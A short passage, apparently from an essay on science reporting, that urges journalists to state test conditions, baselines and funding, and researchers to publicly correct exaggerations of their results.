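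Most headlines have room for the words "in a test", even if they can't include a confidence interval. Reporters can put the baseline in the first few paragraphs and ask what the result does *not* show, who funded the work, and who would gain from the proposed rule. Researchers who find their results misreported should say so publicly, even when the exaggeration helps a policy they support.
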